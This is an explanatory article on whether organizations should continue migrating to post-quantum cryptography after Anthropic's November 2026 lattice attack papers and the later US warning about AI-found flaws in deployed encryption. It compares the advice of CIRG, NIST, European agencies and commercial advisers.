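# Post-quantum migration advice after Anthropic's lattice papers of November 2026

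## What the lattice papers found, and the encryption they concern

Post-quantum cryptography consists of public-key schemes that run on ordinary computers but should resist attacks from quantum ones. Governments and companies are partway through replacing RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large quantum computer would break, with these schemes. Nobody has built a quantum computer that large, but the work started early because it takes years and a spy can record encrypted traffic today and read it once such a computer exists.

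This migration relies mostly on two US standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. Both get their security from lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography. One of them contains a quantum algorithm that solves the mathematical problem behind both standards faster, in theory, than any earlier method. But against the versions in use, the algorithm is far slower than older attacks, which nobody can carry out either. Much of the confusion that week came from people who had heard only one of these two facts.

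### One connection to a bank

When someone logs in to a bank's website on a café's Wi-Fi, the password crosses the café's router, an internet provider's network and perhaps an undersea cable. An eavesdropper could be anywhere along the way, as Ben-Sasson (2026) explained to general readers in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*. The padlock in the browser means that the browser and the bank did two jobs before the page loaded.

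One job is key exchange, which lets the browser and the bank's server agree on a secret number even if they have never shared a secret before. No onlooker can work out the number, even by reading every message they send each other. They then use it to encrypt the rest of their messages with a fast cipher such as AES. Quantum computers pose little threat to AES, so nearly all the concern is about the key exchange.

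The other job is checking identity, because a shared secret doesn't protect the user if it is shared with the café owner instead of the bank. The server sends a certificate, a file that ties the bank's name to a public key. An organization that the browser already trusts has digitally signed the certificate, and the server also signs part of the conversation. Anyone can check that a signature was made with the matching private key, which only its owner holds. Software updates are also checked using digital signatures.

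If key exchange breaks in 2035, anyone who recorded the café's traffic in 2026 will be able to read it. A break in signatures that year would let an attacker start impersonating banks, but it wouldn't expose the earlier traffic.

RSA and elliptic curves do these jobs with arithmetic that is easy to do and hard to reverse. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret primes. Multiplying the primes is quick, but ordinary computers can't recover them from the product if they are large enough. In elliptic-curve cryptography, which handles most key exchange today, a computer starts with a public point on a curve, adds it to itself a secret number of times, and publishes the resulting point. It is hard to work out the secret number from the two points.

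In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that quickly factors large numbers and computes discrete logarithms. It works because both problems contain a hidden repeating cycle whose length reveals the secret, and quantum computers are very good at finding that length. They can't break all encryption by trying every answer at once, though people often imagine they can. Anyone designing a replacement therefore wanted a problem with no such cycle, or at least none that anybody could find.

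NIST, the US standards agency, began looking for replacements in 2016, announced its first choices in 2022 and finalized three standards in 2024 (Information Age, *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?*, 2026). ML-KEM is the replacement for key exchange. The browser sends a fresh public key, and the server uses it to encrypt a random secret that only the browser can decrypt. ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are for signatures, but SLH-DSA doesn't use lattices.

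ML-KEM has spread quickly for something so new. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Keegan Ryan (2026) of the security firm Trail of Bits lists deployments in most web servers and browsers, including Chrome and Safari, in the messaging apps Signal and iMessage, and in OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines. ML-DSA is further behind. Some deployed systems sign software and certificates with it, but there has been less hurry because a signature forged in the future can't expose past conversations.

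### Lattices with and without structure

On a sheet of paper, a lattice is the grid of points you can reach from a starting dot by following two arrows, forward or backward, any whole number of times. Naru News' *What is lattice-based cryptography?* describes the two classic puzzles about such a grid. One is to find the grid point closest to the starting dot, and the other is to find the grid point closest to a given point off the grid. Both are easy to solve by eye on paper. In several hundred dimensions they become extremely hard, and for a long time nobody found a fast way to solve them, even with a quantum computer.

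Encryption uses a form of the stray-point puzzle called learning with errors, or LWE. Naru News gives a toy example with two secret numbers, a = 2 and b = 3. If the published equations are 2a + 3b = 13 and a + 4b = 14, anyone can recover the secret with school algebra. If they are slightly wrong, such as 2a + 3b = 14 and a + 4b = 13, the same algebra gives the wrong values, a = 3.4 and b = 2.4. With two unknowns, an attacker could try a few small corrections. Real schemes have hundreds of unknowns and keep only the remainder of each sum after dividing by a fixed number, so there are far too many corrections to try.

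Another published equation might be 3a + b = 9, which happens to be exact. To encrypt a bit, the server, which doesn't know a or b, picks some of the published equations at random and adds them. Adding this one to 2a + 3b = 14, for example, gives 5a + 4b = 23. For a 0, the server sends that equation unchanged. For a 1, it first adds a large number, say 10, to the total and sends 5a + 4b = 33. The browser knows a and b, so it knows the true total is 22 and reads an error of 1 as a 0 and an error of 11 as a 1. An onlooker can't tell which kind of equation was sent. ML-KEM uses a much larger and more careful version of this method, and the bits the browser recovers become the shared key.

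In plain LWE, the numbers in front of the unknowns are random and independent of one another, so 256 equations with 256 unknowns need a table of 65,536 numbers. Cryptographers call this kind of lattice unstructured or generic. In the structured kind, the 256 numbers in the first row determine the whole table. Each row repeats the one above, moved over by one place, and the number that drops off the end returns to the front with its sign flipped. This makes keys smaller and the arithmetic much faster, which matters because computers do this arithmetic at the start of every web connection.

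Mathematicians describe that shifting pattern as multiplication in a power-of-two cyclotomic ring, and the length of the row, 256 here, is the ring's degree. ML-KEM and ML-DSA put several such blocks side by side, which makes their lattices module lattices, and the number of blocks is the rank. ML-KEM-512, ML-KEM-768 and ML-KEM-1024 all have degree 256 and have ranks 2, 3 and 4, so the number in each name is the degree times the rank.

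The regularity that saves so much space might also help an attacker. For years there was little evidence for this worry. In 2016 and 2017 researchers found quantum algorithms that located fairly short vectors in the simplest structured lattices, those of rank one, but the algorithms did not extend to the schemes then heading for standardization. Ryan notes that the best practical attacks essentially treat a structured lattice as a generic one. Some people were uneasy anyway. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, writing hours before the papers came out, recalled asking colleagues in 2022 "why dance on the ledge?" when larger keys would allow the use of a less structured problem. Aaronson (2026) says in *Now It Can Be Told* that no answer ever fully made sense.

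### Four papers and a bad fortnight

Anthropic produced the results with unreleased Claude models while testing what its systems can do. An earlier model had already found a serious weakness in HAWK, a candidate signature scheme, which Anthropic reported in July in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The new work targeted the mathematics underlying standards already deployed. The company sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November and published two weeks later so that outsiders could check the work, according to Otto (2026) in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*.

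In the two weeks in between, rumors spread that an AI lab had broken RSA, and Elon Musk repeated them, as Information Age reported. The lattice papers don't break RSA. The 2 December announcement about undisclosed discoveries does concern encryption now in use, but it is separate from these papers. Aaronson, who had heard about the work beforehand, couldn't see why Anthropic didn't release the paper once the rumors started, since there was no imminent threat to anyone.

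As rumors spread about encryption discoveries, a website appeared for the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers who offer to review new attacks and advise on how to disclose them. Steve Weis, who works at Anthropic, publicized the group and then clarified that it was independent of the company. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, found nothing on the site about how CIRG picks its cases or whether it has any formal authority.

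CIRG's membership is a much better reason to take it seriously than its website is. Its members include many of the people who know lattices best: Chris Peikert of Michigan, Daniele Micciancio of UC San Diego, Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT, Phong Nguyen of Inria and ENS in Paris, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, Noah Stephens-Davidowitz of Cornell, Alexander May of Bochum and Divesh Aggarwal of the National University of Singapore.

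The other thirteen work across cryptography and complexity theory: Dan Boneh of Stanford, Alessandro Chiesa and Giacomo Fenzi of EPFL, Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins, Nadia Heninger of UC San Diego, Aayush Jain of Carnegie Mellon, Yael Tauman Kalai and Ryan Williams of MIT, Huijia Lin and Stefano Tessaro of the University of Washington, Jonathan Rouach of QEDIT, Justin Thaler of Georgetown and Eran Tromer of Boston University. All serve in a personal capacity.

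CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) advises continuing the migration, but it also asks standards bodies to prioritize schemes with more diverse designs, even if they are somewhat less efficient. The group's members have spent their careers on lattices, and Lyubashevsky helped design both standards, which could raise doubts about their neutrality. But the request for more diverse designs makes theassessment seem like more than a defense of lattices. The limited review is a better reason for caution. Anthropic gave the drafts to "several" of the members, who had fourteen days, and CIRG itself called the assessment initial.

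Anthropic published the proofs with a version for Lean, a program that checks each logical step, so readers don't need to worry about gaps in the argument. But in Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), the computer scientist Richard DeMillo points out that a formally correct proof may not match every claim in the published text. Anthropic lists such departures in a file alongside the proofs. DeMillo also points out, more importantly for anyone running a server, that a theorem about how an algorithm behaves on ever larger inputs doesn't establish that anyone can use the algorithm to break any encryption.

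The main theorem is of that type. It describes how the number of steps grows with the degree of the ring, n. With polynomial growth, such as n^3, doubling n multiplies the work by a fixed factor, in this case eight. With exponential growth, such as 2^n, adding just one to n doubles the work, and cryptographers hope an attacker will face growth of this kind. Quasi-polynomial growth lies between the two but is much closer to polynomial. A typical example is n^(log n), where the exponent increases very slowly with n.

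Anthropic's algorithm runs on a quantum computer in quasi-polynomial time. CIRG gives the running time as roughly n^(poly(k) · log n) for a module lattice of rank k, where poly(k) is some polynomial in k. For a fixed rank, this is n^(O(log n)), where the O stands for an unstated constant. The algorithm covers certain module-lattice problems, including some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, the structured forms of the equation puzzle. ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on Module-LWE. FN-DSA, another lattice signature scheme that NIST is standardizing, uses a related problem called NTRU, and Ryan counts FN-DSA among the schemes whose strength cryptographers should now reassess.

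Aaronson concluded that nobody can consider Ring-LWE and Module-LWE hard for quantum computers any more, and that some of the main forms of post-quantum cryptography "are not really 'post-quantum' at all". That is a fair statement about complexity theory, but it is too strong as a description of ML-KEM running on a bank's server. Aaronson says in the same post that current encryption is in no imminent danger.

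The other three papers, which got far less attention, strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices, which are slower than structured ones and need bigger keys. Anthropic also said it had found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, structured or not. CIRG calls this "meaningful evidence" for the post-quantum security of the unstructured systems.

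A failed search for attacks is much better evidence of security if it was long and varied than if it took an afternoon. CIRG seems to have had this in mind when it urged AI labs to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort went into each. Still, a model's failure to find an attack on unstructured lattices is better evidence if it found a new one on structured lattices than if it found nothing anywhere.

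### Faster in theory, slower in practice

A new attack can be faster than an old one for large n but slower for smaller n. This would happen, in an invented example, if the old attack took 2^(n/2) steps, which is exponential, and the new one took n^(20 · log₂ n) steps, which is quasi-polynomial.

| Degree n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^1280 |
| 1,024 | 2^512 | 2^2000 |
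| 4,096 | 2^2048 | 2^2880 |
| 16,384 | 2^8192 | 2^3920 |

The new attack becomes faster than the older one somewhere past n = 4,096, at a point cryptographers call the crossover, and its advantage eventually becomes enormous. But both attacks are impossible to carry out at sizes that large. The claim that the new attack is faster for all large enough n is asymptotic. Someone with data to protect at n = 256 needs the concrete claim for that size, which is that the new attack takes 2^1280 steps.

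According to CIRG, the real attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations even against the smallest versions of the two standards, ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44. The group reached this lower bound after using AI models to help optimize the attack, and its assumptions favor the attacker. The number 2^1000 has 302 digits. If every atom in the observable universe had performed a billion operations a second since the Big Bang, the total would have about 107 digits. CIRG calls the scale "galactic". An MIT cryptographer quoted in Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026) spoke of quantum computers "larger than the Earth", which if anything understates the scale.

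CIRG gave no figure for the best earlier attacks, saying only that they are already far beyond practical reach, but older figures show the scale. NIST wanted the smallest version of ML-KEM to be about as hard to break as AES-128, which has 2^128 possible keys. In their submission to NIST, the scheme's designers estimated that the best attack they knew of would take about 2^151 operations, with considerable uncertainty in both directions. The new attack's 2^1000 operations are 2^849 times as many. Even this comparison favors the new attack, because it counts a quantum operation as equal to an ordinary one, and quantum operations require vastly more resources.

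The theorem and the estimate of the attack's computational work lead to opposite conclusions, mostly because of how the standards increase their security. The speed-up appears as the degree n grows, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n fixed. Moving from ML-KEM-512 to ML-KEM-1024, for example, leaves n at 256 and raises the number of blocks, the rank k, from two to four. Because k is in the exponent of CIRG's formula, adding blocks makes the new attack require more work. FN-DSA does raise n, from 512 to 1,024 between its two versions, which in principle helps the attack. But that is a single doubling, and Ryan describes the degrees at which the attack would give an advantage as extremely large.

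None of this proves that degree 256 is safe. The theorem is about n going to infinity and gives no information about n = 256. The only reassurance comes from CIRG's estimate, which applies to the attack as it stood on 30 November. CIRG thinks it reasonable to expect improvements in the near future, and Aaronson likewise says that the constants "can be and very often are improved".

Ordinary tuning would not be enough to bring the attack from 2^1000 down to 2^151. Doubling its speed takes only 1 off the exponent, so closing that gap would require about 850 doublings. A new idea could shrink the exponent much faster. In the invented example, replacing the 20 with a 2 reduces the work at n = 256 from 2^1280 to 2^128. Nobody has published an idea of that kind for the real attack, and there may not be one. But if the attack did become a threat, it would be through such an idea, and there might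 not be a long run of small warnings first.

Another asymptotic result with no practical effect had appeared nine days earlier. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) applies to LWE the method OpenAI had used in October to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the long-standing belief that a certain basic logic problem always takes exponential time. (The author line credits ChatGPT, "with a lot of prompting" from the cryptographer Nigel Smart.) Unlike Anthropic's attack, this one needs no quantum computer. Its running time grows slightly more slowly than exponentially, provided that a theorem from the earlier work holds. But the constants are so large that Smart rules out any concrete crossover with existing attacks and says the attack is not practical. Smart also extends the argument to unstructured LWE, so unlike Anthropic's result, whose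 speed-up comes from the algebraic structure, it is not evidence that structure in particular is the weak spot.

Anthropic's own assessment is fairly restrained. The company said the results "do not have practical, real-world consequences for today's ...", and that it had checked whether the method could threaten widely deployed schemes and found that it could not. It still calls ML-KEM and ML-DSA two of "the strongest public key algorithms available". But it also said that the findings "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices", and called them "a limited signal" that someone could find further weaknesses there. Anthropic had reason to exaggerate its own discovery and, after a fortnight of rumors, to play it down, but the outside reviewers reached nearly the same conclusions.

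"Limited" seems about right for now. Before November, part of the case for structured lattices was that years of expert work had found no way to exploit the structure against schemes like these. That is no longer true, at least for an attacker with an extremely large quantum computer. The margin is still wide at the parameter sizes in use, but cryptographers have had very little time to test it against this line of attack. Ryan, writing the day after publication, expected it to take weeks or months to work out what the result means for the standards.

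## Whether to continue the migration or wait

On 1 December, an organization halfway through its migration was paying to replace RSA and elliptic curves with ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but Anthropic had just lowered its long-term confidence in the mathematics behind the two new schemes. The organization could continue, pause until cryptographers knew more, or abandon the migration and keep the old schemes.

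Most of the advice was to carry on. Anthropic told organizations to keep migrating, as Chowdhary (2026), in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings*, reported, and CIRG agreed. Between them they recommended that organizations:

- continue moving to post-quantum schemes (both)
- use hybrids, which combine two schemes so that an attacker must break both (both)
- build agile systems, in which engineers can quickly replace a scheme that turns out to have a flaw (both)
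- choose the highest security level each application can support (CIRG only)

Akamai, which delivers web traffic for other businesses, told customers in *Don't Panic, Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Edition* not to change their plans. Ryan, at Trail of Bits, told organizations already using the new schemes to do nothing and those still planning to watch for further guidance. The most urgent advice came in *AI and encryption*, a Fortune commentary published on 4 December 2026 by Pete Membrey, chief research officer at the VPN company ExpressVPN. He urged businesses to switch now but not to rely on the new encryption alone.

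The table gives each adviser's main advice, with a dash where that advice doesn't cover the point.

| Adviser | Continue or pause | Hybrid | Security level | Urgency | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Continue | Yes | – | "As soon as possible", from 2 December | Sells AI models; made the discovery |
| CIRG | Continue | Yes | Highest each application can support | Don't delay | No product; some members design lattice schemes |
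| Ryan (Trail of Bits) | Users: do nothing. Planners: watch for guidance | – | Keep the current one unless standards bodies drop it | None for now | Sells security reviews |
| Akamai | Continue | – | – | Keep to existing plans | Sells web delivery and security |
| Membrey (ExpressVPN) | Switch now | Yes | – | High | Sells post-quantum VPN connections |

Trail of Bits, Akamai and ExpressVPN all sell more when customers worry about encryption. That incentive is a reason to check their arguments, but it can't explain why Ryan told people to do nothing, or why CIRG reached much the same view as Membrey.

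A bigger worry is that the five judgments aren't independent. Akamai openly aligns itself with CIRG, and the belief that the attack is impractical comes mainly from Anthropic's paper and CIRG's cost estimate. If both were badly wrong, most of the advisers would be wrong too. The case for continuing would still hold even if those estimates were off by a fairly large amount.

### Why CIRG advised against delay

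CIRG advises against delay because it would keep organizations on older schemes that a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources than it would need for ML-KEM. In 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit RSA number would take about 2.6 billion (roughly 2^31) of the most resource-intensive basic quantum operations. CIRG estimates that the new attack on the smallest version of ML-KEM would take far more than 2^1000 operations. The two counts use slightly different units, but that difference is far too small to account for the gap.

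Anyone who could run Anthropic's attack could have broken RSA and elliptic curves long before, so it makes no sense to stay on RSA because of this attack. Staying might make sense if someone found an attack on ML-KEM that ran on ordinary computers, or on a quantum computer too small to break RSA. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers. The security firm Latacora, in *The post-quantum right answers for December 2026* (2026), calls the lattice work impressive but "certainly no reason to avoid rolling out" post-quantum schemes.

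### Membrey's argument

Membrey starts from an apparent contradiction. On Monday Anthropic cast doubt on the new encryption, and on Wednesday the NSA told operators of the most sensitive US systems to adopt it immediately. Membrey thinks both make sense, for these reasons:

1. The new encryption is less certain than people had hoped.
2. The old encryption is certain to fail once someone builds a large enough quantum computer.
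3. Attackers can record data now and read it later, so the harm begins before that computer exists.
4. Businesses should therefore switch now, but they shouldn't rely on the new encryption alone.

Shor's algorithm, public since 1994, would break the old encryption, and an attacker lacks only a quantum computer large enough to run it. Nobody knows whether a practical attack on the new encryption exists. Membrey goes too far in writing that "it may only be a matter of time". CIRG expects the current attack to improve, but leaves open whether the improvements will reduce the computation needed to break the standards.

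Membrey cites a merger, a patient's history and the identity of a journalist's source as examples of data that must stay secret for ten years. Once an attacker has copied encrypted traffic, its owner can't add better protection to that copy. A hospital that switches to post-quantum encryption in 2029 instead of 2026 gives eavesdroppers three more years of patient records to collect.

To see why the last step, using both schemes, matters so much, suppose a company estimates a 30% chance that someone will break its old key exchange while its data is still sensitive, and a 5% chance that someone will break the new one.

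| Key exchange | Risk if the new scheme has a 5% chance of failing | Risk if it has a 90% chance of failing |
|---|---|---|
| Old scheme alone | 30% | 30% |
| New scheme alone | 5% | 90% |
| Hybrid of both | At most 5% | At most 30% |

An attacker has to break both the old scheme and ML-KEM to break a hybrid of the two, so the hybrid is at least as secure as the stronger one. Even someone who thinks lattice schemes will almost certainly be broken has no security reason to leave ML-KEM out of a hybrid, provided that the software works properly. This is the best argument against waiting, because it holds whether or not lattice schemes turn out to be secure. It assumes that the organization keeps the old scheme running alongside ML-KEM, and it applies less well to signatures.

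Membrey also describes AI as a "second clock" running alongside progress in quantum hardware, and suggests that 50 years of progress might now take five, though that figure is a guess. The general worry is reasonable, but faster progress in attacks threatens the new schemes as well as the old ones. On its own, the worry is a better argument for hybrids and replaceable algorithms than for ML-KEM in particular.

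### When a large quantum computer might arrive

Researchers have steadily lowered their estimates of how large a quantum computer must be to break RSA-2048, the common version of RSA with a 2,048-bit key. Membrey gives estimates of a billion qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits) in 2012, 20 million in 2019 and under a million in 2025. The best machines with low enough error rates have hundreds of qubits.

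Part of the latest drop in the qubit estimate came from allowing the computer more time. Gidney and Ekerå's design would finish in eight hours with 20 million qubits, while the 2025 estimate is for a million qubits running for under a week. That is 160 million qubit-hours for the earlier design and at most 168 million for the later one. The drop still matters, because a million good qubits are much easier to build than 20 million, and an extra week makes little difference to a spy who has already waited ten years for a secret.

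According to published estimates, a quantum computer would generally need fewer error-corrected qubits to break a 256-bit elliptic curve than to break RSA-2048. Curves of this kind protect most key exchange today, so a forecast of when RSA-2048 could be broken may be a little late for the systems that matter most.

Membrey cites the Global Risk Institute's survey of quantum computing experts. On average, they put the chance of a machine that can break RSA-2048 within ten years at between 28% and 49%, the highest the survey had recorded. Membrey calls this "this year's" survey but links to a page about the 2025 edition.

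Both percentages come from the same respondents. Each respondent chooses a band of probabilities, and the institute averages the answers twice, once using the cautious end of each band and once using the optimistic end. Membrey's phrase "almost 50-50" is based only on the optimistic average. The survey question is also about a machine that breaks RSA-2048 within 24 hours, so the slower computer in the 2025 estimate might not count.

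An organization can justify preparing for such a machine without believing that one will probably be built. Even on the higher figure, the chance that one will exist in ten years is slightly under half. But 28% is still an enormous risk for a hospital's records, and the damage would be irreversible.

Expectations also seem to have moved since the survey. In October, Valsorda (2026) wrote in *(Post-Quantum) Cryptographic Right Answers* that the timeline "dramatically shifted in early 2026" and that there was now consensus on finishing the migration by 2029. "Consensus" is too strong, since French and German agencies were still working to dates between 2030 and 2035. Still, Valsorda's view deserves some weight because he maintains widely used cryptographic software. The lattice papers can't explain his urgency about migrating, since they came out after he wrote.

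Claudia Plattner, who heads Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, said that Germany must expect code-breaking quantum computers "from 2030 onwards". The remark, in Euro Security's *Germany sets standards for secure identity documents*, was about when the country must be able to issue quantum-secure identity cards. It makes more sense as a planning assumption than as a prediction that such a computer will arrive that year. Agencies have to plan for an early date because exposing secrets by being a year late is worse than spending money ten years too soon.

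### The case for waiting

None of this disposes of the practical objections, and a sensible manager could raise at least three of them.

The most obvious reason to wait is the risk of paying for the migration twice. If an organization moves to ML-KEM in 2027 and cryptographers find a serious weakness in 2029, it will have to pay for another move. But much of the cost of the first move is for work that engineers can mostly reuse if they later need a different scheme. They have to find every place where the organization uses RSA or elliptic curves, update old software, make room for larger keys, and test the results with suppliers and customers.

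Many web services get post-quantum encryption through routine updates, and most people who browse with it did nothing to get it. *Bonus Drop #135 (2026-12-05)* (hrbrmstr, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of human web traffic through Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large part of the web, already uses post-quantum encryption.

The objection is stronger for products such as identity cards, cars and electricity meters, where a second migration could mean replacing the hardware. A manufacturer whose chip can never be updated has reason to hesitate over which scheme to build in, but shipping the chip with only elliptic curves would be worse. If the schedule allows, it would be better to delay the design long enough to make the chip updatable.

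Waiting also has risks. According to Chowdhary, the NSA warned that delay could raise costs, disrupt critical systems and expose sensitive information, but gave no figure for the extra cost. Higher costs are plausible, because an organization that starts late has to compete with everyone else for the same engineers. But without numbers, nobody can say that waiting always costs more than migrating twice.

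The second objection is that hurried changes cause faults. Ryan thinks people who rush to change keys or settings are more likely to expose their data by mistake than to lose it to the new attack. Even careful changes can cause trouble. When Chrome turned on an early version of ML-KEM by default in 2024, some websites stopped loading. Some servers and firewalls were built to expect the browser's opening message in one network packet, but it no longer fit because the post-quantum public key is 1,184 bytes, compared with 32 for X25519.

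Engineers found those faults, and could repair them, because Google turned the feature on and websites visibly broke. A company that waits until a deadline forces it to migrate will meet the same faults with less time to fix them. This objection is a very good reason to test on a few systems first and keep a way to undo the change, but not much of a reason to start later.

The remaining objection, which has some precedent, is that the standards may change. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a post-quantum scheme that NIST was still considering, in about an hour on a single processor core. Google and Cloudflare had tried SIKE on real web traffic three years earlier, but they had paired it with X25519, which still protected that traffic after SIKE was broken.

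New schemes can be broken suddenly and with ordinary computers, as SIKE was. But the companies that tried SIKE early lost very little, because they had used it as part of a hybrid in systems they could easily change. Anyone who had used SIKE alone would have been most at risk.

A new standard also takes years to arrive. In March 2025 NIST chose HQC, which doesn't use lattices, as a second standard for post-quantum key exchange, and expected to publish the final version in about two years. HQC will supplement ML-KEM, not replace it. An organization that waits for HQC won't have the standard until about 2027, or products that support it until later still, and eavesdroppers can keep recording its traffic in the meantime. An organization that has already moved to ML-KEM could add HQC or switch to it later.

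An organization can still sensibly leave some systems alone. If it will retire a server next spring, and none of the server's data will need protecting by summer, replacing the key exchange now gains very little. That decision depends on the server and its data, and hardly at all on the lattice papers.

### "Do nothing" and "switch now"

Ryan's advice to do nothing was for organizations that already use the new schemes, so it does not contradict Membrey's. For such an organization, leaving things as they are is better than the alternatives. It could replace its ML-KEM keys, but the new keys would rely on the same mathematics. It could go back to X25519 alone, but that would restore the weakness that the migration removed. Or it could rush to a less familiar scheme and perhaps make a mistake.

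If an organization still uses X25519 alone and does nothing, anyone recording its traffic will be able to read that traffic once a large quantum computer exists. An organization that follows either Ryan's advice to current users or Membrey's advice to everyone else will be running ML-KEM.

Most organizations will need both pieces of advice. A company's website may already use a hybrid because its hosting provider turned one on, while the link between its offices still relies on elliptic curves and its backup system on RSA. The company should leave the website alone and start migrating the other two. An announcement that "we use post-quantum encryption" may apply to only some systems, so someone has to check each one.

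Ryan also told current users to prepare, in the long run, to change key sizes or algorithms if standards bodies withdraw the ones they use. CIRG's advice to choose the highest security level was for organizations "adopting the current NIST standards", so it probably doesn't require reconfiguring every working server immediately.

Ryan and Membrey differ on what organizations that are still planning should do. On 1 December, Ryan told them to watch for guidance from experts and standards bodies, although CIRG had advised continuing the migration the day before. They differ partly because Ryan wrote before the US government's separate warning about encryption in use and before NIST had commented on the papers.

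### What NIST and the European agencies said

On 3 December, NIST said it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards (NIST, 2026). It told organizations to "aggressively accelerate" their planned transition, starting with high-risk and critical systems, and to act with urgency and care. This guidance came two days after Ryan advised planners to wait for guidance.

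NIST's statement makes its recommendation clear but leaves the mathematical questions open. NIST was assessing its own standards, and three days after publication is very early for a confident verdict on a new line of attack. It also called for existing projections to be re-evaluated because AI tools are improving so quickly. That seems wise, and it leaves room for NIST to change its advice.

ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, is a useful check because it didn't create the standards. On 4 December it said it largely shared CIRG's technical conclusions. But it also saw the attack's new use of known mathematical tools as a possible basis for future improvements, and said it would update its recommendations if later work made that necessary.

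ANSSI advised organizations to continue migrating, use hybrids, choose the highest security level possible and adopt standards based on a variety of hard problems. It remarked that CIRG's recommendations were the same ones ANSSI had been making for many years. ANSSI had recommended hybrids because the newer schemes might turn out weaker than expected, and Anthropic had just given people a reason to take that possibility more seriously.

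*Quantum Technologies and Quantum-Safe Cryptography*, which Germany's BSI published before the papers, had also warned that attacks could improve at any time, with or without quantum computers. It recommended hybrids and adaptable systems. BSI's *Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026), part of an annual report from November, called hybrids a central measure during a transition lasting until 2035.

The day after the papers appeared, four German professors told journalists that there was no immediate danger and that existing recommendations still applied for the time being (Müller-Quade, Jager and colleagues, 2026, *Gerüchte um Verschlüsselung*). Two days later, the BSI also saw no immediate, widespread threat to the encryption in standard use, but it urged a rapid and consistent move to quantum-safe schemes (Unternehmen-Heute, *BSI empfiehlt zügigen Umstieg auf quantensichere Kryptografie*).

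The BSI's reason was broader than the lattice attack. The agency said that AI's progress in mathematics had made it harder to judge how secure any cryptographic scheme is, and that it couldn't rule out dangerous results, including unpublished ones. This is a more careful version of Membrey's point about a second clock. Anyone who plans to wait for a clear warning may not get one, because the first people to find a practical attack might keep it secret.

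Claessens (2026) reported on 4 December, in *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie*, that German authorities haven't ruled out shortening their deadlines and that the European Commission shares the American concerns about AI and cryptography. The existing deadlines are already fairly close. In 2024 the BSI and partners from 17 other EU countries called for the most sensitive uses to be protected by the end of 2030, and ANSSI wants all sensitive systems to have migrated by then.

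Membrey also cites a US timetable, under which organizations would phase out today's vulnerable encryption after 2030 and stop using it after 2035. Those dates come from a draft transition report that NIST published in November 2024 and had not finalized by mid-May 2026.

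## The separate warning about encryption already in use

Until 2 December, the case for migrating depended on the threat of a quantum computer that nobody has built. That day, the US government announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography already in use. It didn't reveal which cryptography was affected or how serious the weaknesses were. In two days, the official advice had changed from continuing as before to moving faster, and almost nobody who had to follow it could check the reason.

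### The announcements, in order

The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) advised the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. These systems hold classified information or are essential to military and intelligence work. The agency's reasons were that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, and that quantum computers were still a concern. A technical advisory released with its press release listed what operators should do, starting with an inventory of their cryptography.

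The NSA did not name a company or an algorithm. As Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Prince*, it also did not claim that anyone had broken an algorithm. Still, Edoardo Persichetti, who has researched mathematical cryptography at Florida Atlantic University, called the warning "quite rare" in an interview for *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026).

The same day, the NSA issued a calmer statement jointly with the White House's cyber office and CISA, the agency responsible for the security of civilian networks. The three confirmed that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries about cryptography in use. Their current assessment, made in consultation with the companies, was that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". But they gave readers no way to test that assessment. Hurst (2026), in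 *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, pointed out that the statement omitted which algorithms the discoveries affect, how much security margin those algorithms have lost, and what an attack would cost.

Late that evening Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle urged organizations to "accelerate the migration as soon as possible", according to Oreskovic (2026), in *Amazon, Apple, OpenAI, Anthropic and other top AI and tech companies*. They cited the government's advisory as their reason, so their statement supported the advice but added no evidence for it. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, went further on X, writing that "we were briefed on something", that it was a big deal, and that he couldn't give all the details yet. Some readers replied by pointing to the government's sentence about no immediate and widespread threat.

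Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) commented twice on 2 December. Around midday, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that the NCSC had responded to the lattice papers by telling organizations to keep to the existing timetable. After the NSA's advisory, the NCSC called for "urgent action", but in line with the same timetable. Hurst summarizes that timetable as finishing the most important work by 1 January 2031, with a measured approach for most users and systems.

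The next day the Financial Times reported that the discoveries had come from OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technical officer, told the newspaper that the discovery was "new" and "valid", concerned other algorithms in current use, and posed no immediate threat. Until then, the only public assurances had come from the US government and American companies. Whitehouse's confirmation is useful, but the NSA had briefed the NCSC, so both agencies may have relied on the same evidence.

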